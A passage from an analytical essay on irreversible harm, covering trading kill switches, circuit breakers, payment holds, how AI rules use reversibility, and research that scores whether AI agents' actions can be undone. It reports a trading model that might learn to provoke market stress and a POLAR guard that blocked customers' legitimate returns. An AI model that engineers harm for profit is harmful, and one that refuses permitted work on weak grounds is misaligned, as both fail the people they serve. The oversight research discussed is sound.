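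The SEC (2013) found that Knight had several controls earlier in the process but no adequate ones at the last step before orders reached the market. It also faulted Knight for having no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule.

A quick alert would have helped even without a hard limit. At the average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and took on $12 million of positions every five seconds. If losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost less than $1 million by stopping after five seconds. But Knight was already subject to the US rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate that March. Its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending system failed.

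### Circuit breakers

Exchanges also stop trading when prices fall too fast. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, sets out the US thresholds, which depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
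| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Individual stocks have their own limits. Shares of most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches that limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The first market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988. They did not trigger in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes how regulators responded by lowering the thresholds. The revised breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, starting on 9 March. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) made them permanent.

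A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, whether or not the harm is irreversible. Trades made before the halt normally stand, but the pause gives traders time to check whether the fall reflects real news before they commit to more trades. It also harms anyone who urgently needs to sell, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell first. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%. On two of the first four trading days, the market fell 5%, paused for 15 minutes, and reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the system. Traders probably sold faster because the second threshold was so close to the first, though Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

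### Which trades can be cancelled?

During the flash crash, some shares in large companies traded for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before 2.40. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

Nobody knew the 60% cutoff while trading. If someone had bought a $40 share for $15, the trade was cancelled, but a purchase at $17 stood. A trader who had bought at $15 and resold at $30 could have only the purchase cancelled, and would then owe a share they did not have. In a joint report later that year, staff of the SEC and the derivatives regulator found that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. The possibility of cancellation can therefore drive away buyers in a crisis, when sellers most need them.

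The exchanges replaced this improvised rule with fixed thresholds. Under the rules they adopted in September 2010, a firm normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review. During regular hours, a trade could count as "clearly erroneous" only if it was at least this far from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error:

| Stocks affected | Reference price | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
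| Fewer than 5 | Up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 | $25.01 to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 | Over $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

If the suspect trades were in one $40 stock, a sale at $37 could be cancelled but a sale at $39 stood. If they were spread across 20 such stocks, a sale at $37 stood too. Requiring a larger price drop before cancelling makes sense when many stocks are involved, because cancelling would disrupt many more later trades, and a fall across the market is more likely to be genuine.

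Knight's trades fell under the last row, so the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more. At a threshold of 10%, trades in dozens of stocks might have qualified. Knight wanted more cancellations, but the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, reportedly refused.

That decision nearly destroyed Knight, which survived only because investors put in $400 million within days. But if firms could cancel their expensive mistakes, they would have less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Cancellation would also have taken money from traders who had done nothing wrong and may already have resold the shares. The thresholds depend only on the price and the number of stocks, so nobody has to argue about who was at fault.

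Exchanges have since made cancellation even rarer. A trade within the price limits for single stocks normally stands, because the limits are meant to prevent absurd prices.

### Time to change your mind

The law gives consumers time to undo some transactions. US borrowers who use their main home as security for certain loans, such as a home equity loan, can cancel until midnight on the third business day after signing. The lender generally can't hand over the money until then, so cancelling within that period is easy. Borrowers can waive the wait in a genuine personal emergency, so it is more flexible than Medicaid's 30-day wait for sterilisation.

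The right doesn't cover a mortgage used to buy the home. That exception is sensible because undoing the purchase would affect the seller, who may have spent the money on another house. If the lender failed to give the borrower the required documents, the right can last up to three years. Cancelling that late is much harder because the borrower has to repay the loan and has often spent the money.

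Most bank transfers in the United Kingdom arrive within seconds, which helps fraudsters who trick people into sending them money. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold certain payments until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, rather than the end of the next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the customer, and it can use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

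Even an accurate filter would delay many honest payments, because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's filter catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest payments. Out of a million payments, the bank would hold 80 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 honest ones. Most of the honest customers would lose only time, but a family due to complete a house purchase that day could lose the house. The requirement of reasonable grounds is therefore important, since a bank that delayed every large payment would catch more fraud but slow the whole payment system.

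British banks also have to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This compensates the victim, but the fraudster may keep the original money. Reimbursement could make customers less careful, so a bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. It also gives banks a reason to use their power to delay payments.

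### AI agents that trade or pay

Financial authorities have mostly responded to AI agents by applying these existing rules. A February 2026 briefing for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026) covers pre-trade controls, testing and the use of AI in algorithmic trading. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* highlights its clarification that a trade generally counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order, such as its price or size, even when a human intervenes. An investment firm therefore can't avoid the kill function requirement by having a trader approve each order that an AI agent drafts.

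In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of two other dangers. Firms using similar AI models might all make the same trades at once, and a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about. Limits on each firm's orders would do little about the first problem, because every order might look reasonable on its own, but a circuit breaker would at least pause trading.

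FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report, published in December 2025. Its concerns included agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to record what agents do and how to restrict their actions.

Other officials doubt that approval by a person is enough. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that firms retaining overall accountability mattered more (reported in Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

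Ordinary banking gives some support to that doubt, because a second or third approver adds little if everyone relies on the same misleading screen. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, all misunderstanding the same setting in the bank's software. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it only on appeal two years later.

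People also can't approve each action when a system acts as fast as Knight's, which made nearly 1,500 trades a second. Under the EU's throttle, staff set the limit in advance, the software stops when it reaches the limit, and a person decides whether to restart it. An AI agent that makes payments could have a daily spending cap that works the same way, plus a short list of payments that always need approval, such as a first payment to a new recipient.

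The rules on delaying payments fit AI agents less well, because Parliament and regulators wrote them for victims of fraud. If an agent misreads its instructions and pays the wrong company, there may be no fraud to suspect, so the British power to delay wouldn't apply and the reimbursement scheme wouldn't cover the loss. The customer would have to ask the recipient for the money back, and might have to sue.

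## Where do AI rules already use irreversibility?

The European Union uses irreversibility to help decide which AI systems need strict rules, when companies may test them on the public, and how fast companies must report an accident. Canada's government scores it in a questionnaire about its own software, and OpenAI and Singapore include it in voluntary policies. In most of these, it is one consideration among several, and the organisation that built the system or wants to use it usually makes the judgement.

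### Harm that is irreversible by law

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of products such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

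Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk uses. A new use must fall within one of the list's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how many people the harm could affect, whether they can opt out and whether a person can override the system.

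Another of the eleven criteria is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. Under the same criterion, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

Without that clause, the Commission would have to choose a baseline, a time limit and a cost limit, and then find out whether anyone could meet them. Hiring tools are already on the list. Suppose one rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the next morning the employer notices and invites her to an interview. The employer has undone most of the harm within a day. Under Article 7 the outcome still isn't easily reversible, however good the employer's complaints process is, because the rejection affected her right not to suffer discrimination.

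The clause is simple and hard to game, but it makes the criterion almost useless. The Commission can only add uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and the clause treats all such harm alike, so the result is the same for every candidate. The Commission has to rely on other criteria, such as the intensity of the harm, to distinguish a system that might delay someone's benefits by a week from one that might send an innocent person to prison.

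Article 7 also separates restoration from compensation. The Commission must consider whether EU law already provides effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". A right to have a wrong decision corrected therefore counts in a system's favour, unlike a right to sue for money.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

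| | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Even after December 2027, the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the Commission's additions to the list within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

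### Testing on real people

The Act's testing rules are stricter about reversibility. Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system under real conditions, normally for up to six months, before putting it on the market. An authority has to approve the plan, and the people involved generally have to consent. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

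A company that can't meet this condition can't run the test, however small the likely harm. A university could test software that ranks applicants, for example, as long as staff could set the ranking aside before sending out offers. Withdrawing offers afterwards would be much harder.

The 2026 amendments add a separate testing route for AI in cars, trains, aircraft and, for the first time, machinery. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow real-world tests of these products, and their national rules must include conditions (d) to (j) from Article 60's list. They don't have to include condition (k), which requires that people can reverse the system's decisions.

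Article 60a leaves out the reversibility condition, which is understandable because nobody can reverse a driverless car's decision to pull out in front of a lorry. But this removes the condition for products whose mistakes can kill within seconds. Article 60a instead requires a testing plan agreed with an authority and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The ordinary safety law for each type of product still applies. These requirements may protect people well, but they work by preventing accidents rather than by making decisions reversible.

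### Two days for a power grid, ten for a death

Once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, has to report serious incidents. The Act recognises four kinds:

- death or serious harm to someone's health,
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

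The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets similar deadlines for developers of models with systemic risk (normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP). Developers can sign the Code voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement:

| What happened | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
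| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines don't depend on how permanent the harm is. Death is irreversible, yet a company has five times as long to report a death as a wrecked power grid. This is probably because a failing grid endangers many other people, whom the authorities can still protect if they hear about it quickly. Stolen model weights may be as impossible to recover as published ones, but companies have five days to report the theft.

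To trigger the two-day deadline, a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Suppose an error by an AI system that balances a power grid leaves a region without electricity for 12 hours. That is serious, but the power comes back, so the deadline probably doesn't apply. If the blackout hurt nobody, caused no serious damage and infringed no rights, the provider may not have to report it at all.

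The error could also burn out transformers that take a year to replace. The Act sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a year's disruption counts as irreversible. The provider has two days to decide, though the Act makes this easier by allowing an incomplete first report. A clearer solution would be to copy the US definition of a serious injury from a medical device, which includes injuries that needed treatment to prevent permanent damage. A provider would then also have to report a blackout that engineers ended just in time to save the equipment.

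A company investigating an incident can irreversibly destroy evidence of what went wrong by changing the system. The Act therefore requires the company to tell the authorities about any change that might affect a later evaluation of the causes before making it.

Providers normally report to a national authority. Under the 2026 amendments, some will report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They will do so for most high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model they also developed, and for high-risk systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The deadlines are the same.

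Because the Act's deadlines bind only providers of high-risk systems, they will have little practical effect before December 2027. The Code's deadlines matter sooner because the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### What makes a risk "systemic"?

The Code also refers to irreversibility at an earlier stage, when a developer decides which risks to assess. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix describes what makes a risk systemic.

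The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Six other characteristics only contribute, including that the harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The Code uses this phrase for lasting changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort or resources to remedy.

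Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic. If a model gives one user bad financial advice and he permanently loses his savings, the harm isn't systemic because it doesn't spread. A model that let criminals shut down thousands of companies for two days might pose a systemic risk even if every company recovered fully.

The Code's definition is more practical than a literal one because it takes the cost of repair into account. A forest that could grow back after decades of expensive work would presumably meet it. But the Code gives no figure for "extraordinary", so each developer judges what counts for its own model, though the AI Office can challenge that judgment. The definition also applies to the harm, not the developer's decision. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it meets the definition only if lasting harm could follow.

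### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has gone further than the EU in trying to score reversibility. Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has covered software that makes federal decisions about people or helps officials make them. Before using such software, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four impact levels.

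Under the 2023 version of the directive, software at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision. The department's most senior official had to approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve Level IV systems.

An appendix to that version described the effects that decisions at each level would often have. These ranged from "reversible and brief" at Level I, through likely reversible at Level II and difficult to reverse at Level III, to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. Earlier guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat likewise distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. However, the total score determined the level, and reversibility contributed very little to it, so an irreversible decision did not necessarily belong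 at Level IV, as these descriptions might suggest.

The Canadian government has since brought its description closer to the scoring. Its draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the four degrees of reversibility but added the context in which the system operates and the risk from the data it uses. The directive was amended on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), also treats reversibility as one factor among several.

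### How many points is irreversibility worth?

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes the question "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" The possible answers are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. The next question asks how long the impacts could last, from "brief" to "perpetual". Neither question sets a cost limit or explains what would count as reversal.

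In results that departments published under an older version, "reversible" scored 1 point, "brief" scored 1, and effects that last some months scored 2. This suggests that each question's four answers score from 1 to 4. If the current version uses the same scale, the reversibility question contributes at most 4 of the 169 points (2.4%), and the two questions together contribute at most 8 (4.7%). Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would add 3 points, while each level spans about 42. In the older version, a system got 4 points for drawing on several sources of data and 4 for connecting to other IT systems.

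The maximum scores for each area of the current questionnaire support the same conclusion without any assumption about individual questions. The 20 questions about impact, which include those on reversibility and duration, are worth up to 52 points, while the 16 about data are worth up to 55.

| Hypothetical answers | Points | Share of 169 | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score on impact, none elsewhere | 52 | 31% | II |
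| Highest score on everything except data | 114 | 67% | III |
| Lowest score that reaches Level IV | 129 | 76% | IV |

Even a system with the most serious possible impact, including permanent effects, would not reach Level IV unless it also scored at least 15 points for its data. Real systems will score some points in every area, but the table shows that an irreversible effect alone can do little to raise a system's level.

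Good preparation can also outweigh irreversibility. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for consultation and other precautions can deduct 15% from its risk score. This would move a system with a risk score of 95 from Level III to Level II. The deduction is the same whether or not the precautions would help reverse a wrong decision.

Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which for the reversibility question is presumably still "reversible". This rule contradicts the option-value argument and rewards departments for not investigating. A better default would be to treat an unknown answer as "difficult to reverse" until someone has checked.

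### Two departments that answered "reversible"

Published assessments show how departments interpret the question. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers two tools the department uses to sort work permit applications. The tools can find a routine applicant eligible, but they can't refuse anyone, and officers make every final decision. The department answered "reversible", explaining that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision.

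The department treats a possible reversal as a certain one. A worker who wins in court after several months may have lost the job in the meantime, much as Eldridge lost his home while he waited for his disability benefits. The department also reasoned that the impact of "most refusals" isn't perpetual, but this doesn't address the remaining refusals. Its stronger argument is that the tools never refuse an application. Their most likely direct harm is sending a simple application to a slower queue.

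Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for unemployment benefits. Each year about 300,000 claims need recalculating because of new information. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the claims it expects to stay unchanged and concentrate on the others. The department put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%. In the worst case it described, the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more.

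The department answered that the effects were reversible and brief. Asked to explain, it wrote only that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers focus on important cases, which has nothing to do with reversibility. Money owed to a claimant is easy to restore in principle, but an officer will recalculate a closed claim only if the claimant asks or a random check selects it, and people who don't know they were underpaid are unlikely to ask. The system was rated Level I, where the directive then required no notice to claimants and no outside review. The 2024 draft would require notice at every level, which would make such errors somewhat easier to reverse.

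### OpenAI's fifth criterion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks from its models. Under the version published in April 2025, OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says the last criterion covers harm that people feel as soon as it occurs, or that is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

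The "or" makes this criterion much broader than irreversibility. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country would qualify because its effects are immediate, even if engineers could restore every system within a week. The criterion excludes only harms that are both gradual and remediable, which is sensible because a company can respond to those as they appear. But it is difficult to tell which gradual harms are remediable. A slow change in how children learn, for example, may look remediable until a whole generation has left school.

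Irreversibility helps determine which risks have capability triggers at all. In an April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical harm, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and stopped tracking persuasion. A gradual shift in public opinion would fit the irreversibility criterion poorly, though it might also fail others, such as measurability.

OpenAI chose the criteria and applies them itself. It applies them to types of harm rather than particular releases, so it tracks a qualifying risk both for models it could withdraw and for models whose weights it plans to publish.

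### Singapore's approval points for agents

Singapore's guidance comes closest to using irreversibility as a trigger for oversight of individual actions. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. The framework lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect how much harm the agent could do, along with its access to sensitive data and outside systems. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance where an agent must stop and ask a person. Its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments.

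Judging each action separately suits agents because the same agent may draft an email, which its user can discard, and then send it, which usually can't be undone. A questionnaire completed before launch, like Canada's, gives the same answer for both actions.

The examples also show why irreversibility alone is too broad a test for approval. An agent that answers customers might send thousands of messages a day. If a person had to approve each one, the agent would save little work, and the person would probably soon stop reading them before approving. The framework warns of this automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. An organisation would therefore need to add its own threshold, such as requiring approval only for messages that make a promise or go to someone new.

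Of all these instruments, only the EU's testing condition and Singapore's approval points make irreversibility enough by itself to stop something, and Singapore's are voluntary:

| Instrument | Function of irreversibility | Definition | Who decides | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 7 | One of eleven criteria for adding a high-risk use | Harm to health, safety or rights is never "easily" reversible | European Commission | Supports stricter duties |
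| AI Act, Article 60 | Bars a real-world test | People must be able to reverse and disregard outputs | Company, with an authority's approval | No test |
| AI Act and Code, incident reports | Part of one category of incident | None | Company | Report within two days |
| Code, systemic risks | Contributing characteristic | Permanent, or extraordinarily hard to remedy | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | Supports assessing the risk |
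| Canada's assessment | One question of 65, plus one on duration | Four answers, with no cost limit | Department | Probably a few points |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Half of one of five criteria | No feasible remedy | OpenAI | Helps a risk qualify for capability triggers |
| Singapore's framework | Risk factor and reason for approval | Examples only | Organisation using the agent | A person approves the action |

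## Can we measure whether an AI agent's action can be undone?

Singapore's framework recommends that an agent stop and ask a person before an irreversible action, but it gives only examples of such actions. A busy agent may take thousands of actions a day, so software has to check whether most of them are reversible before they happen. Researchers have made more progress with single actions than with whole deployments, because an engineer can run one action on a test copy, try to reverse it and compare the result with the original.

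### Five reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. An action is a single use of a tool, such as one command to a database. The paper classifies each action by what the person or agent responsible could do afterwards, assuming the action works as intended.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act freely |
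| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

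R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the second, because it can contain the old values without giving anyone the power to restore them. A public message fails the third, because people who read it before it was deleted still know what it said.

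If the software doesn't recognise an action, it assigns R4. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite and gives an unknown answer the lowest score. Treating unrecognised actions as irreversible will cause some needless interruptions, but it gives whoever adds a new tool a reason to document how to undo its effects.

The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool, since the same database tool may be able to read or erase records. The software starts from the tool's broadest use and lowers the class only for narrow uses that someone has listed as safe. A database command that begins with "SELECT", the usual word for reading data, doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because it can call functions that change data.

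*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's own working context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and changes to the outside world. It counts an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or the cost of one would be prohibitive, so someone still has to set a cost limit.

### Four actions by a shop's agent

Suppose an online shop's agent edits a draft reply, issues a refund, emails a customer and deletes the live order database. The definitions suggest these classes:

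| Action | Likely class | What the class depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a private draft | R1 | R4 if there is no copy of the earlier version |
| Issue a refund | R2 or R3 | Whether the shop can take the money back without the customer's help |
| Email a customer | R4 | Nothing, once the email has arrived |
| Delete the order database | R3 or R4 | Whether a complete backup exists |

Refunds are awkward to classify because they may themselves need undoing, though people usually think of a refund as the way to undo a charge. An agent that refunds $500 instead of $50 has sent an extra $450 to a customer who may not return it. The action is compensable if the shop can charge the card again at a known cost, and R3 if the shop has to ask the customer to return the money.

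The email is R4 even if its content is harmless, because the classes measure recoverability, not severity. A correction may limit the damage, but the customer has still read the first version. The shop could create a recovery window by holding every email for ten minutes before delivery, much as a bank can hold a suspicious payment before it becomes final.

Even with a backup, the deletion doesn't count as restorable (R1), because it takes the shop offline, and Waghmare and Sufi put changes to a system's availability in R3. Deleting a disposable test database could be R1 if the agent first saved a complete copy and could restore it by itself.

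### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi have published a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Class | Share of tools | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect (R0) | 62% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 6% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3% | 18 |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 7% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21% | 115 |

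More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4. Agents use some tools far more than others, so this share doesn't show how often they take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool uses by customers' agents and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels, often without information about what the customer's wider system did, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where files usually have saved versions. Judging each action alone also misses harm that builds up over many actions.

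To check the registry, a reviewer looked at 150 of its tools and rated 148. The ratings exactly matched the registry's class for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

Waghmare and Sufi rightly don't treat the 50.7% match rate as the registry's accuracy. The registry's labels are drafts written with AI help, so a mismatch doesn't show which rating is wrong. A match is also weak evidence that a label is right, because the reviewer was Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, and 139 of Sufi's ratings were AI suggestions approved in batches. At least one of those suggestions was wrong because it didn't account for an option that lets a search tool write a file. The sample also included all the R1 and R2 tools, which are the hardest to classify. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

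The reviewer agreed with the registry on one of the 31 tools it calls restorable and put the other 30 in a higher class. The disputes were partly about who might have seen a change and who would be able to reverse it. They matter because R1 is the highest class in which an agent may act without asking. The reviewer's ratings would require approval for 36 of the 65 rated tools in R0 and R1. Only two tools moved the other way.

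Tool makers can already attach simpler labels under the MCP standard, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these into their own classes for 481 tools and got a different class for 118. No standard label covers compensation, so none translates into R2. For 61 tools, whether the agent has to ask would depend on which of the two systems is used.

Sorting actions into finer classes doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. In 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, mostly customer service, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a crude rule that asks before every change. Saving copies of files beforehand would have avoided only one of those requests. The classes might avoid more requests in work that is mainly file editing, but this test gives no evidence of that.

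### Trying the undo

A label is a prediction that recovery will work, and an experiment can prove it wrong. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, sometimes let a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the text that they tried:

| Change by the second writer | Restore the old file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
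| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Second writer's work lost | No change made | Only the agent's edit removed |
| On the same line | Second writer's work lost | No change made | No change made |

Restoring the old file brings back exactly the earlier state, so it erases any work a colleague has done on the file since. The cautious methods protect that work, but they sometimes leave the mistake for a person to fix.

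The same thing happened in a database. The software created a table, a second writer added a row, and deleting the table then erased the row. Afterwards the database looked as it had at the start, so a test that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Other results depended on details that a general label would leave out. In Git, a system that keeps past versions of code, the registry rates saving a new version as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but when the save completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo did not restore Git's record that the merge was in progress. When a closed browser tab was reopened, unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

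These experiments were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims, so we can't estimate from them how often recovery fails in general. But they show that the existence of an undo command is a poor reason to let an agent act alone.

### POLAR: searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program search for a way back before the agent acts. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be undone. When the agent proposes an action, or a sequence of them, the program works backwards from the last one and looks for a step that would reverse each. Every reversing step gets a score:

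| How the original action can be undone | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the list-writer's confidence in the entry, and "loss" is the share of value that compensation fails to recover. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

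score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

Suppose an airline's agent wants to move a passenger from a Tuesday flight to a Wednesday one. It could move her back later, but someone would have to pay the fare difference, so moving her back would count as compensation. If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so it would allow the change. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the change. If the agent also planned to email the passenger a travel certificate, that step would score 0, and so would the whole sequence.

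The formula makes each refusal easy to inspect, because the program can identify the step that caused it. But the numbers come from judgement. The loss is fixed in advance for each type of cost, so a fare difference of $20 gets the same score as one of $2,000. The score also combines certainty with loss, so a free and exact reversal that the list-writer is only 76% sure about would score the same as a fairly certain one that loses a fifth of the value. And POLAR never carries out the reversal to see whether it works.

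Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks, where one model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. On shop tasks, another model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because they had effects outside the system. Customers are entitled to ask for returns and exchanges, so low reversibility alone was a bad reason to refuse them.

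It is unclear whether POLAR's search for a way to undo an action caused even the airline gains. None of the airline's tools exactly reverses another. Rebooking a cancelled trip, for example, creates a new reservation number. So when Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals, it blocked almost every change, yet the average score rose by 0.087. The full system gained 0.080 in a separate run. Weak models may simply do better when something stops them from changing anything. The tests also scored completed tasks, so they don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

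### Relative reachability

POLAR needs a person to list each tool's effects. An older approach is meant to work without such a list, by checking which situations an agent could still reach after it acts. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed it for agents that learn from rewards. They wanted an agent that would walk around a vase instead of through it, but would still break eggs if asked to make an omelette.

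Their measure compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

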